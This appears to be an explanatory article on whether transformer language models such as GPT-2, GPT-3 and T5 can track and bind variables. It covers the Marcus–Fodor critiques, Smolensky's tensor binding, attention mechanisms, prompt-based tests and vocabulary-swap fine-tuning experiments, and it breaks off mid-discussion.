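# Can transformer language models track and bind variables? The evidence from GPT-2 onwards

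## What binding a variable means, and how a transformer might do it

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early and much-studied example, and later chatbots descend from the same design. Variable binding is the ability to attach a value to a name and retrieve it when the name appears again. Programs and algebra depend on it, and so does much of ordinary language. The reader of a story, for example, has to remember who is holding the key. About thirty years before the transformer, researchers were already disputing whether a network trained only to predict the next word can acquire this ability or merely stores links between particular words.

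Four lines of code contain most of the problem:

```
x = 5
y = x
x = 7
print y
```

The program prints 5. A *variable* is a name or placeholder, such as x or y here, that can stand for different values at different times. A *binding* is the link between a variable and the value it currently holds. Line 1 binds x to 5. Line 2 gives y the current value of x, which is also 5. Line 3 *rebinds* x from 5 to 7, but y keeps its value because line 2 copied the number rather than linking the two names. To work out what line 4 prints, a reader has to *dereference* y, which means going from the name to its value, through other variables if necessary. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, call each step in such a chain a *hop*, so going from y to x and then from x to 5 takes two hops.

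Researchers also use "binding" for the link between an entity and its attribute, such as a person and the city where they live. Not every link between distant words is binding. In "The key to the cabinets is rusty", the verb must agree with "key", not the nearer "cabinets", but this is a grammatical dependency in which no variable takes a value, as the page *Binding* in Oliver's Notes points out.

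A system can print 5 without tracking anything. It could, for instance, always return the first number in the program. Two more lines expose that trick:

```
z = 3
x = 5
w = 9
y = x
x = 7
print y
```

| Procedure | Four-line program | Six-line program |
|---|---|---|
| Latest number (also the one nearest to the y in the last line) | 7 | 7 |
| First number | 5 | 3 |
| Number nearest to the place where y first appears | 5 | 9 |
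| Go from y to x, then take x's latest value | 7 | 7 |
| Follow every assignment in order | 5 | 5 |

The 3, the 9 and the 7 are *distractors*, wrong candidates placed so that a shortcut would pick them. The fourth procedure comes closest to real variable binding, because it follows the chain of names correctly and gets only the timing wrong.

### How a conventional computer does it

A computer's memory consists of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Suppose x has cell 104 and y has cell 105. Line 1 writes 5 into cell 104. Line 2 copies the contents of cell 104 into cell 105. Line 3 overwrites cell 104 with 7, and line 4 prints the contents of cell 105, which is still 5. A cell can also hold a pointer, which is the address of another cell. If line 2 had stored the address 104 in y's cell and line 4 had followed that pointer, the program would have printed 7.

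The copying in line 2 works for any content. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the example of an 8-bit processor that can copy a row of eight 1s even if no earlier input had a 1 in the rightmost place, because it copies each bit into the corresponding bit of the target. Wu and colleagues describe the same arrangement as separating the computing machinery from the values it works on, so that one procedure handles all inputs without a separate answer prepared for each.

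### The case against neural networks

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed modelling the mind with networks of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that such networks lack a structure that thought requires. Their main argument rests on what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, because each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by arguing that both sentences consist of the same parts in different slots, and that any noun phrase can fill either slot. The slots work like variables. They argue that thought is systematic in the same way, so mental representations must have parts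 and slots too.

They also argue that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can get more memory, in the form of a longer tape, without any change to its program. A network whose only memory lies in its connections has no equivalent of the tape, and adding units to it changes the computation as well as the storage.

Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that one can build a symbol-manipulating machine, which could bind variables, out of network units. They would then call the network the material in which a classical architecture runs. Finding names, addresses and copying inside a transformer would therefore refute the claim that such networks can only associate, but not Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of what thought requires.

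The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested this complaint with experiments. He trained a small network to reproduce its input, a string of ten binary digits. When the training set contained all 1,024 strings, the network learned the task. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden (intermediate) units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference. When Marcus informally asked people about a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

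The cause lies in back-propagation, the usual training method. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, it sets

change in weight = learning rate × error at *j* × activation of *a*.

If the tenth digit is 0 in every example, the tenth input unit has activation zero, so the product is zero and the connections leading out of that unit never change. The error at the tenth output unit depends on that unit's own target, which is always 0. The other nine output units can affect the tenth only through the hidden units they share, and Marcus argues that this does not extend the rule to the tenth digit. He calls the effect training independence. The network generalises to new combinations of feature values that all occurred in training, which make up its *training space*, but fails outside it.

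Marcus also trained a recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". A recurrent network takes one word at a time and carries forward a trace of the earlier words. After "a blicket is a", Marcus's network did not produce "blicket"; in some runs it produced "rose" or "tulip". By the same reasoning, a network trained on 999 such words would still fail on the thousandth. Experience with the missing items in another task did not help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all the strings, both even and odd numbers, and then to reverse only the even ones. It did not generalize reversal to the odd ones.

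Marcus qualifies this argument in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). A network that returns 1110 for 1111 has made a legitimate induction from the data, though not the one humans make. And a network with a single input unit, whose activity level is the number, generalises copying at once, because a connection of weight 1 passes on any number. The problem arises when many units together encode one variable. For human-like generalisation, Marcus calls for a system that distinguishes variables from their instances, represents relations between variables, binds instances to variables, applies its operations to arbitrary instances, and extracts such relations from examples. He also offers evidence that humans generalise this way from early on. After listening for two minutes to strings like "ga na ga", seven-month-old infants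 attended longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which keeps it, although all the test syllables were new.

Marcus later made a similar case against GPT-2, but his original proof applies only partly to transformers. In his network each place in the string had its own connections, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every place in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place can serve in another. The argument still applies to a token that never occurred in training, because nothing has adjusted the vector that stands for it. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, make the stronger claim that the argument applies to today's learned word vectors "without modification", whatever their scale. They are promoting a memory design of their own, and they ran no comparison with language models.

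### Bindings as products of vectors

Smolensky says his 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack, published two years earlier. The paper shows how a network without numbered cells can hold several bindings at once in the same units. Each variable, or *role*, gets a vector (a list of numbers), and so does each value, or *filler*. The binding is their outer product, a grid that contains every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role. To store several bindings, the network adds their grids.

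Two dimensions are enough to try it. Let the role vectors be (1, 1) for x and (1, −1) for y, and let the filler vectors be (1, 2) for the number 5 and (3, 1) for the number 7. When the four-line program reaches its last line, x holds 7 and y holds 5:

```
x holds 7      y holds 5      sum
3   3          1  -1          4   2
1   1          2  -2          3  -1
```

We recover y's value by multiplying each row of the sum by y's role vector, entry by entry, and adding the products within each row. The first row gives 4·1 + 2·(−1) = 2 and the second gives 3·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 4. Dividing (2, 4) by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for 5. The same steps with (1, 1) return (3, 1), the vector for 7.

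This reading was exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose instead that y's role vector is (1, 0), which overlaps with x's, (1, 1). The sum then has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and reading it with (1, 0) yields (4, 3), which is the vectors for 5 and 7 added together. Smolensky calls this intrusion and measures it as the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the one used for reading. Here that is 1, so the wrong value comes through at full strength. Reading with (1, −1) instead, which has a dot product of 1 with y's role and 0 with x's, returns the correct value, (1, 2). Smolensky proved that such an exact reading exists whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Since a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* independent vectors, the width of the network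 limits how many variables it can hold without error.

To rebind x from 5 to 7, the network must subtract "x holds 5" from its store before adding "x holds 7". Otherwise, a query for x returns a mixture of the two values. Marcus objects more generally that a tensor product only stores a binding, so copying or comparing values takes further machinery. Nested structures also require many units, because each level multiplies the size of the grid. Chuma and colleagues cite Marcus's estimate of around ten million units for five levels. Still, Smolensky's construction shows that distributed patterns of activity can keep track of what belongs to what, though it leaves open whether training on text would lead a network to such an arrangement.

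### What is inside a transformer

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words, word fragments, digits or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*, in a table learned during training. The model also receives information about the order of the tokens. Each token position then has one vector, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. The final vector at the last position determines a probability for every possible next token. Training has no step specific to variables. It compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text and uses back-propagation to adjust all the weights so that this token becomes more probable.

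Within a layer, one component processes each position by itself. The others, the *attention heads*, move information between positions, and any binding across a text has to pass through them. From the residual stream at every position a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* (the last is a vector, and has nothing to do with the value of a program variable). It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at all positions *j* up to and including *i*, and then forms a weighted sum:

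output at *i* = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × value at *j*,

where weight(*i*, *j*) is proportional to exp(query·key / √*d*), *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. In GPT-2 and similar models information flows only from left to right, so no position receives anything from later text.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) connects this with Smolensky. Keys act as roles and value vectors as fillers, while the query determines which role a position looks up. The match is soft, so a head can mix fillers. If the scaled scores of two candidates differ by 4, the higher-scoring one gets about 98 per cent of the weight; if they are equal, the head returns an even blend of both, much as overlapping role vectors did in the grid. The paper therefore restricts the analogy to cases where keys are nearly at right angles and attention falls on few positions.

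A transformer could process the four-line program as follows. In line 1, the name x and the number 5 are at different positions, so a head in an early layer first copies the identity of x to the position of the 5. That position can then provide a key for x and a value vector for 5. At the x on the right of line 2, the query of a head in a later layer matches that key, and the head adds 5 to the residual stream there. Another head copies the name y to the same position from the left of the line. When the value of y is needed, a query for y matches the end of line 2 and the 5 is copied from there. A circuit that matches an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came with it is called an *induction head* circuit, and *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that variable binding often relies on such circuits. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer that uses its residual stream as memory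 in a broadly similar way.

The left-to-right restriction makes rebinding easier on this route, because the end of line 2 cannot receive anything from line 3. If a head has copied the 5 there, the later 7 cannot change it. A model that waits until the last line to trace y to x and look up x's number finds two candidates, and needs some record of the order of the assignments. Oliver's Notes divide the task into two parts, marking the right source and routing attention to it. A model may do the first well and the second badly, in which case the answer comes from a nearer distractor even though the correct value was available.

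### Telling binding from its imitations

A correct answer is weak evidence that any of this took place. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) note that people tend to infer that a model has acquired a rule because it succeeds at a task the rule describes. This inference assumes that the model would fail without the rule, which they find earlier studies had not established. In their toy example, where the vocabulary is just the letters a and b, "map any input to itself" and "map a to a and b to b" produce identical outputs, but only the first is a rule over a variable. The second describes an *associative model*, whose output depends on learned links between particular inputs and outputs. Such a model can even handle some new items if their embeddings are close to those of familiar ones.

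Accuracy also has to be compared with what guessing would achieve, and that baseline is easy to get wrong. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gave three models prompts that name two people and their cities and then ask for one person's city. Each model uses roughly a billion parameters at a time, though OLMoE 1B-7B has more in total. OLMoE 1B-7B ranked the right city first in 91 per cent of cases, OLMo 1B in 79 per cent and Pythia 1B in 49 per cent. To count as correct, the city had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, so guessing between the two cities is the wrong baseline, although the paper treats Pythia's score as essentially chance for that reason. When only the two cities were compared, Pythia rated the right one higher in 73 per cent of cases, against the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It therefore had some information about who lived where, though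 far from enough to be reliable.

Better tests change the problem so that a shortcut and real tracking give different answers. Distractors do this, and work best in *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ in a single token that changes the right answer but not the shortcut's. Another test is to rename the variables. If x becomes q and y becomes m throughout, the program still prints 5, and a model with *renaming invariance* gives the same answer as before, while one that has linked the letter x with certain numbers may not. A harder test uses *unseen symbols*, tokens that did not appear in the training examples for the task, as with Marcus's blicket. It matters whether the token is new only to the task or new to the model altogether, because a token new only to the task already has a usable embedding from earlier training.

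Longer chains show whether a model has only memorised patterns of one or two hops. Failure on them is harder to interpret than success. Each hop uses the result of the previous one, so a model with a fixed number of layers may run out of steps even if it handles each binding correctly. Rebinding tests whether the model uses the order of assignments or just collects every value the text assigned to a name.

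A model can also reach the same right answer through more than one internal mechanism. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) distinguishes a *positional* mechanism, which retrieves, for example, the second entity in the list, from a *symbolic* one, which matches the content of the query wherever the entity appears. The two are indistinguishable on lists that always have the same layout. Changing the layout can separate them, but an experimenter can only rule out shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues see no reliable way to exclude all associative explanations from inputs and outputs alone.

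Researchers therefore use *causal intervention*, which means replacing part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input to see whether the output changes as predicted. Wu and colleagues use a form called the interchange intervention. To apply it to the four-line program, researchers would run the model on the original and on a version that begins with x = 8. They would then copy the residual-stream vector at the end of line 2, at some middle layer, from the second run into the same place in the first, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model now prints 8 instead of 5, that position was carrying y's value at that layer. The same swap at the position of the 7 in line 3 should not change the output. The location matters because swapping the whole vector at the last position after the last layer changes the answer in any model, however the model computed it, and so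 gives no evidence about the method.

Interventions can also test whether a head that attends to the right word is part of the mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* ranked heads by their attention to the correct city. In OLMoE, the model that did best at the task, the answer depended on heads that attend to the preceding token, not on the top-ranked heads.

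## Marcus's tests of GPT-2 and the argument against scaling

In 1998 Marcus had to build his own networks to make his point about copying. By late 2019 he could test GPT-2 on similar questions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. His essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* appeared in the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020.

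Marcus tested GPT-2 informally, by typing the opening of a sentence into a public website that ran the model and reading the continuation. When the prompt described two trophies on a table and then the addition of another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave 24, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Marcus also told it that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, and had it complete "Therefore A is bigger than". One run produced B, and another produced a blank followed by "which can also become a huge hit".

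When Marcus first posted examples of this sort, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the network failed because nobody had specifically trained it on numbers. Marcus responded with prompts about people, objects and places instead. He reports that when the right answer was one of the entities in the prompt, GPT-2 sometimes found it but failed more often than not. It also scored about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark that he had presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He credited GPT-2 with sticking to the characters in a passage, so it usually continued a text about Chris and Terry with more text about them. But he concluded that tracking objects and events over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2".

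### What the prompts test

The cookie question is a poor test of binding, because a model that tracks every plate could fail if it can't count, and another could pass just by copying the number "four" from the prompt. GPT-2's answer about A, B and C, "A is bigger than B", is true but repeats the first premise. An induction head circuit would produce this answer by finding the earlier "A is bigger than" and copying what came next. Marcus reasonably wanted C, but the mistake looks more like a failure to chain two facts than confusion about which letter is which.

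Several other prompts depend on knowledge of the world, such as what happens to someone who drinks hydrochloric acid, or which language people speak on Mykonos. GPT-2 answered Creole for Mykonos, though it answered Greek for Athens. Marcus suggests that its training data probably contained less text about places like Mykonos than about Athens.

Two prompts come closer to testing binding. In one, every person in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. To conclude that Peter loves Susan, a reader has to substitute Peter for "every person". In one continuation, GPT-2 wrote that Peter did not know Susan was a ghost, and in another that he had no love for her at all. The other prompt introduces a man from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, and asks which language the man most likely speaks. The answer takes two hops, from the man to Delphi and from Delphi to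 Greece, with the woman and her city as distractors. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. A model that had mixed up the two people should have answered Italian, which none of the runs did. The mention of Venice may have led to Latin, but three runs are too few to tell.

Website demonstrations like the one Marcus used draw each next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. If GPT-2 had given the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, about four runs in ten would still have gone wrong. Some of the variation between trials therefore comes from the sampling, though Marcus complains that the answers "vary wildly" and treats this as a fault of the model. Comparing the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to Greek and Italian would have been more informative.

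The benchmark score is also of little help, because Marcus does not report the number of questions or the share of them that involve tracking anything. The tests lack controlled variation, in which the same story is repeated many times with the names exchanged or a single event altered. Marcus cites studies by Talmor and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues as systematic evidence on reasoning. Neither he nor the people who later reran his prompts report a controlled binding experiment on GPT-2 itself from 2019 to 2021, though someone may have run one.

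### From the failures to an argument

A month after the essay, Marcus (2020) described in *The Next Decade in AI* what he thought was missing: variables, instances, bindings and operations over variables. Ordinary computer programs already have this machinery, and he had called for it in *The Algebraic Mind*. His argument relies mostly on the operations. A rule such as y = x + 2 holds for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, but a network that has learned from examples is not guaranteed to work for every number. Marcus mentions a system for learning mathematics that summed ones correctly when there were up to six of them but failed from seven onwards.

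He also argues that following a story requires updating an internal model of the situation as things happen, and that GPT-2 has no such model. He told GPT-2 that he had dropped his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". When he described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join, it gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were wrong, though each was the right *kind* of answer, a place in the first case and a number in the second.

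Marcus does not number his steps, but his two texts together yield this argument:

1. Reliable reasoning needs operations over variables.
2. Training a network to predict the next token gives it associations between words, and no such operations.
3. More data and more parameters give it more associations.
4. Scale alone will therefore not close the gap.

Almost nobody would dispute that a system that reasons reliably has to treat x in the same way whatever x holds. In this behavioural sense, reasoning needs operations over variables. Marcus defends a stronger claim on the grounds that symbol manipulation is "the only machinery that we know of" for handling abstract knowledge reliably. This is an argument from the lack of alternatives, and it leaves open whether engineers have to build the machinery in or training might produce it. Marcus accepts that a neural network could in principle implement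 symbol manipulation. He also accepts that symbolic machinery by itself explains nothing about learning, which is why he wants hybrids of the two. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that prediction yields only associations.

### Does predicting words yield only associations?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The New Yorker that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Predicting that a number will follow "the total number is" differs from working out what happened to the trophies.

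That describes GPT-2's mistakes well, but it does not show that a model trained on prediction can only learn what kind of word comes next. A model trained on many programs like the four-line one, each followed by its output, can lower its training loss somewhat by predicting that a number comes next, and lower it further by predicting the right number. The training objective favors any procedure that predicts the right number, whether it is a table of associations or a method for following assignments. Which of these a network learns depends on the data and on what its architecture makes easy to learn.

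Marcus's February paper claims that networks fail to learn operations. It supports this with the failure of a multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network without attention, to copy binary numbers. Marcus gives no argument that this result also applies to transformers, and his evidence about GPT-2 comes from prompts.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong later in 2020 dealt with this difference. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes suggested that scaling up a model like GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, might never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can reason about anything a person can. His worry was about efficiency rather than symbols. He thought that any given architecture performs some kinds of computation efficiently and others extremely inefficiently, and that the search people do when they puzzle something out might be among the inefficient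 ones for a transformer. He expressed "very low confidence" in the post and added in 2023 that nobody should assume he still agreed with it.

One commenter objected that Byrnes seemed to picture a network as a series of multiplications by fixed weights, whereas attention computes some of its multipliers from the input. Byrnes restated the contrast with an example along these lines:

```
fixed weights:   8.21 × (28th entry) + 2.47 × (12th entry)
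attention:       (14th entry) × (92nd entry)
```

Training fixed the numbers 8.21 and 2.47 in the first line, so they are the same for every input, while both factors in the second line come from the input text. This matters for binding because a transformer computes both queries and keys from the program in its context. It can therefore link y to 5 for as long as the program stays there, without storing the link in its weights.

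Byrnes agreed that this seemed important for widening the range of possible calculations, but he did not accept the commenter's further claim that it amounts to a form of learning while the model reads. The commenter granted that pointing to the mechanism was not enough, and that someone would have to show transformers generalising systematically. That seems right, because the matrices that turn a residual stream into queries and keys are fixed after training, and training may or may not have made them work for any name. Still, the exchange undermines the inference that a model trained on prediction can learn only associations, because the transformer architecture allows temporary bindings that Marcus's perceptron lacked.

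This account fits one failure better than Marcus's does, although he later took that failure as support for his view. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models that learn "A is B" in training often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". A model may be able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. Marcus attributes this to the lack of explicit variables and of operations over them. He also reports a remark by Owain Evans, who led the study, that models succeed when the prompt contains the fact. Facts stored in the weights seem to work in only one direction, as associations would, but this limitation does not apply to facts in the prompt, where attention can relate any two positions.

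### Does scale only add more of the same?

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 116 times as many as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern (2020) tried it at length and argued that it differed in kind from GPT-2. By his account, GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples and use words or rules newly defined in the prompt. If so, scale had added something close to variable binding, because defining a word in the prompt assigns a value to a name. His evidence is a set of samples he selected, and he concedes that GPT-3 still struggled with common sense.

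Gwern also objected to inferring from failed prompts that a model lacks an ability: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". On this view, a model passes if *any* prompt gets the right answer. The warning is fair, but it makes success too easy. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing a small number correctly, the chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The claim that a model binds variables also covers all names and values, so one success establishes little more than one failure does.

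*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests from August 2020. Douglas Summers-Stay ran them for Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, because OpenAI had not given the two access to GPT-3. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had already tried the prompts on a game that used a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it handled well.

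GPT-3 passed five of the ten tests under the heading "Tracking individuals". In one, four sailors are in a bar, and two of them, Mary and Elizabeth, leave after a long conversation about two fictional characters. GPT-3 correctly named the other two, John and Susan, as those who remained, at both sampling settings. In a story about seven party guests, its answer left only Amy and David at the party, and Marcus and Davis marked it down for omitting George. But two other guests got bored, and the story doesn't say whether they went home, so it is unclear what a full answer would be.

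GPT-3's results on the arithmetic tests depended heavily on details. It got the problem about the six frogs right. Asked how many trophies were left on a shelf of 15 after five were sold and one was added, it answered 15 instead of 11. It failed a question about a jury when the prompt ended in a stray space, but passed when the testers deleted the space. The sampling settings could also distort the results. At a setting called temperature 0, GPT-3 always picks the most likely next token. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that this can lock the model into a wrong answer that it would almost always avoid if it produced several answers and ranked them.

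Two years after the original essay, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. In *My Bet* (2022) he reports that it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He also made up similar questions to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples to the model. He gave the newer version four and a half points on six further prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The table compares answers to the prompts that involve keeping track of something. GPT-2's answers come from Marcus and from Alexander's quotations of him, and the two GPT-3 columns come from Marcus and Davis and from Alexander. A dash means the rerun did not include the prompt.

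| Situation | Right answer | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2020 | Newer GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies, then one more | 3 | 5 | – | 3 |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 4 | 24 | – | 4 |
| Six frogs, two leave, three join | 7 | 17 | 7 | – |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | at the cleaner's | "at my mom's house" | "I have a lot of clothes" | at the cleaner's |
| Keys left in a pub, owner goes home | in the pub | on a genie in a tower | – | "in my purse" |

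Only three of Alexander's first nine prompts appear here, because the other six were about broken bottles, injuries and languages. The newer model failed the one that asks where an object is. Alexander blamed the wording, since "My keys are now" suggests that the keys have moved. The model answered correctly when he asked a plain question about keys on a table in a bar. He concluded that each failure Marcus finds disappears within a year or two. He added that this does not prove Marcus wrong, because someone could patch a primitive chatbot to remember how long a conversation has lasted, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

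In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because getting previously failed examples right does not show that the underlying fault has been fixed, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether those examples had entered the training data. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong, and so could not have noticed any that the newer model had started to get wrong.

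Davis's objection is a good one. If a model has a random 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly, it will get about 50 wrong. Asked those 50 again, the same model will get about 25 right, although it hasn't improved. When Davis ran all the questions from the 2020 tests on the newer model, he found fewer absurd answers, but the gain was much smaller than Alexander had found, and some answers were worse. The 2020 tests were also selective, however. Marcus and Davis had thrown out the prompts that a version of GPT-3 answered well, which makes a model look worse than it is.

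Marcus is right that no list of corrected answers can show that the underlying fault has gone. He offered to bet that, given access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures within a day. Winning that bet would not have shown much, since a model can bind variables well and still make many mistakes about physics or causes. Replacing familiar names and values with unusual ones should lower larger models' accuracy if they merely hold more associations, but hardly change it if they have learned a rule. Neither side tested this. Later experiments with altered Python programs did, and in some of them the larger models did worse.

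Larger models also tend to have more layers (GPT-3 has 96), which give them more steps in which to follow a chain of names. This is a different kind of gain from learning more associations, but any fixed number of layers still imposes a limit. Byrnes suspected this, and later mathematical work made it precise. A commenter told him that GPT-3 sometimes solved a problem it had otherwise failed if the prompt led it to talk the problem through first. Byrnes agreed that this somewhat weakened his point.

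None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale. The newer GPT-3 that Alexander used had also been trained further to follow instructions. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, makes a similar point about reasoning models, which write out and check their work before they answer. It says they are still language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward). Their progress is evidence against the idea that next-token predictors are a dead end, but not against the narrower claim that scale *alone* falls short.

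### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus has kept to his conclusion. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not enough, and point to large models' continuing trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), Marcus repeated his 2025 judgement that language models are not a direct route to AGI, though he allowed that other forms of deep learning, especially those that "play nicer with symbols", might eventually thrive.

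Marcus now sees support for his argument in the AI companies' own products. *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), the software company Antithesis's summary of an on-stage interview, reports him saying that the companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while insisting in public that scaling would be enough. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In May, Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication" on X of what he had argued for 30 years.

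It does support his case for hybrids, but whether the network inside such a system can bind variables is a separate question. When a model writes a Python program that an interpreter runs, the interpreter keeps track of x and y. Correct output shows that the model wrote a correct program, but not that it could have followed the assignments by itself.

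## Learning a rule on one alphabet and applying it to another

A controlled test for variable binding keeps the rule the same and changes the symbols. Neither side in the dispute over GPT-2 ran one, but *Do Transformers use variable binding?*, by Tommi Gröndahl (later Buder-Gröndahl) and N. Asokan, reported one in February 2022. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that read a text in both directions at once. According to the abstract, both models learned to copy or reverse strings even when the test swapped the letters used for the two tasks. In similar tasks where the models had to classify strings, they "completely fail to generalize across vocabularies". Gröndahl and Asokan took this failure as a sign that the networks had no internal variable binding.

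They withdrew the paper in March 2022 because of a coding error. The abstract still circulates, for example on the website DeepAI, but it is not reliable evidence about BERT or RoBERTa. By May, Gröndahl and Guo (2022) had results for another model, T5, which they presented in a demo day poster, *Can Transformers learn symbolic rules?* The rewritten paper followed in March 2023 under a new title, *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* In it, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues no longer conclude that binding is absent and leave the question open.

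### Four tasks, two sets of letters

T5 is a Google model with two parts: an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues took a version with 220 million parameters and *fine-tuned* it, which means that they continued the training of an already trained model on examples of one task. There were four tasks, all on strings of up to ten letters:

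- Copy or reverse: given "copy a b", write "a b"; given "reverse a b", write "b a".
- Copy/reverse detection: given two strings, decide whether the second is a copy of the first or its reversal.
- Palindrome detection: decide whether a string reads the same backwards, as "a b a" does.
- Repetition detection: decide whether any letter occurs more than once.

The letters came from two sets, a to j and k to t. In the *zero-shot* setting, T5 saw only the first set during fine-tuning and only the second in the test. For example, it might learn to recognize palindromes from "a b a" (yes) and "a b b" (no), then have to judge "k l k". T5 had already seen the letter k in its original training, but not in fine-tuning for this task. Later proofs about unseen symbols deal with the harder case, where the symbol did not appear in any of the model's training.

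The *vocabulary flip* uses both sets in fine-tuning but ties each to one answer. For palindromes it looks like this:

```
fine-tuning:   a b a  yes        k l l  no
test:          k l k  (yes)      a b b  (no)
```

In the fine-tuning data, every palindrome uses letters from a to j, and every other string uses letters from k to t. The test swaps the two sets, so a model that has learned "a to j means yes" gets both kinds of test string wrong. When T5 had to write strings rather than classify them, the fine-tuning examples used one set for copying and the other for reversing, and the test again swapped them. In some runs, the researchers gave each fine-tuning example a 1 or 10 per cent chance of using the other set, which produced about 80 or 800 counter-examples among the 8,000 training examples.

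The table gives the share of correct answers in each test.

| Task | Correct response | Zero-shot | Flip, no counter-examples | Flip, 1% | Flip, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | reverse | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy/reverse detection | "copy" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | "reversal" | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome detection | yes | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
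| | no | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Repetition detection | yes | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | no | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The zero-shot scores are high, but a model may be able to score this well without learning the whole rule. If the non-palindromes were random strings, a model that compared only the first and last letters would accept every palindrome and wrongly accept about one in ten of the longer non-palindromes. T5's scores of 1.00 and 0.90 fit this pattern, though that may be a coincidence. Even such a model would still be comparing letters it had never seen in the task.

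### Ability or preference?

A model that has learned nothing should get about half of yes/no questions right, so a score of 0.00 means that T5 had thoroughly learned the wrong rule. The fine-tuning data gave no evidence against this rule, because "letters from a to j mean yes" fits every example there, just as the palindrome rule does. T5 reached an accuracy of 1.00 on that data in all the tasks. Back-propagation changes weights in proportion to the error, so once the letters give the right answer nearly every time, little pushes the network towards a harder rule.

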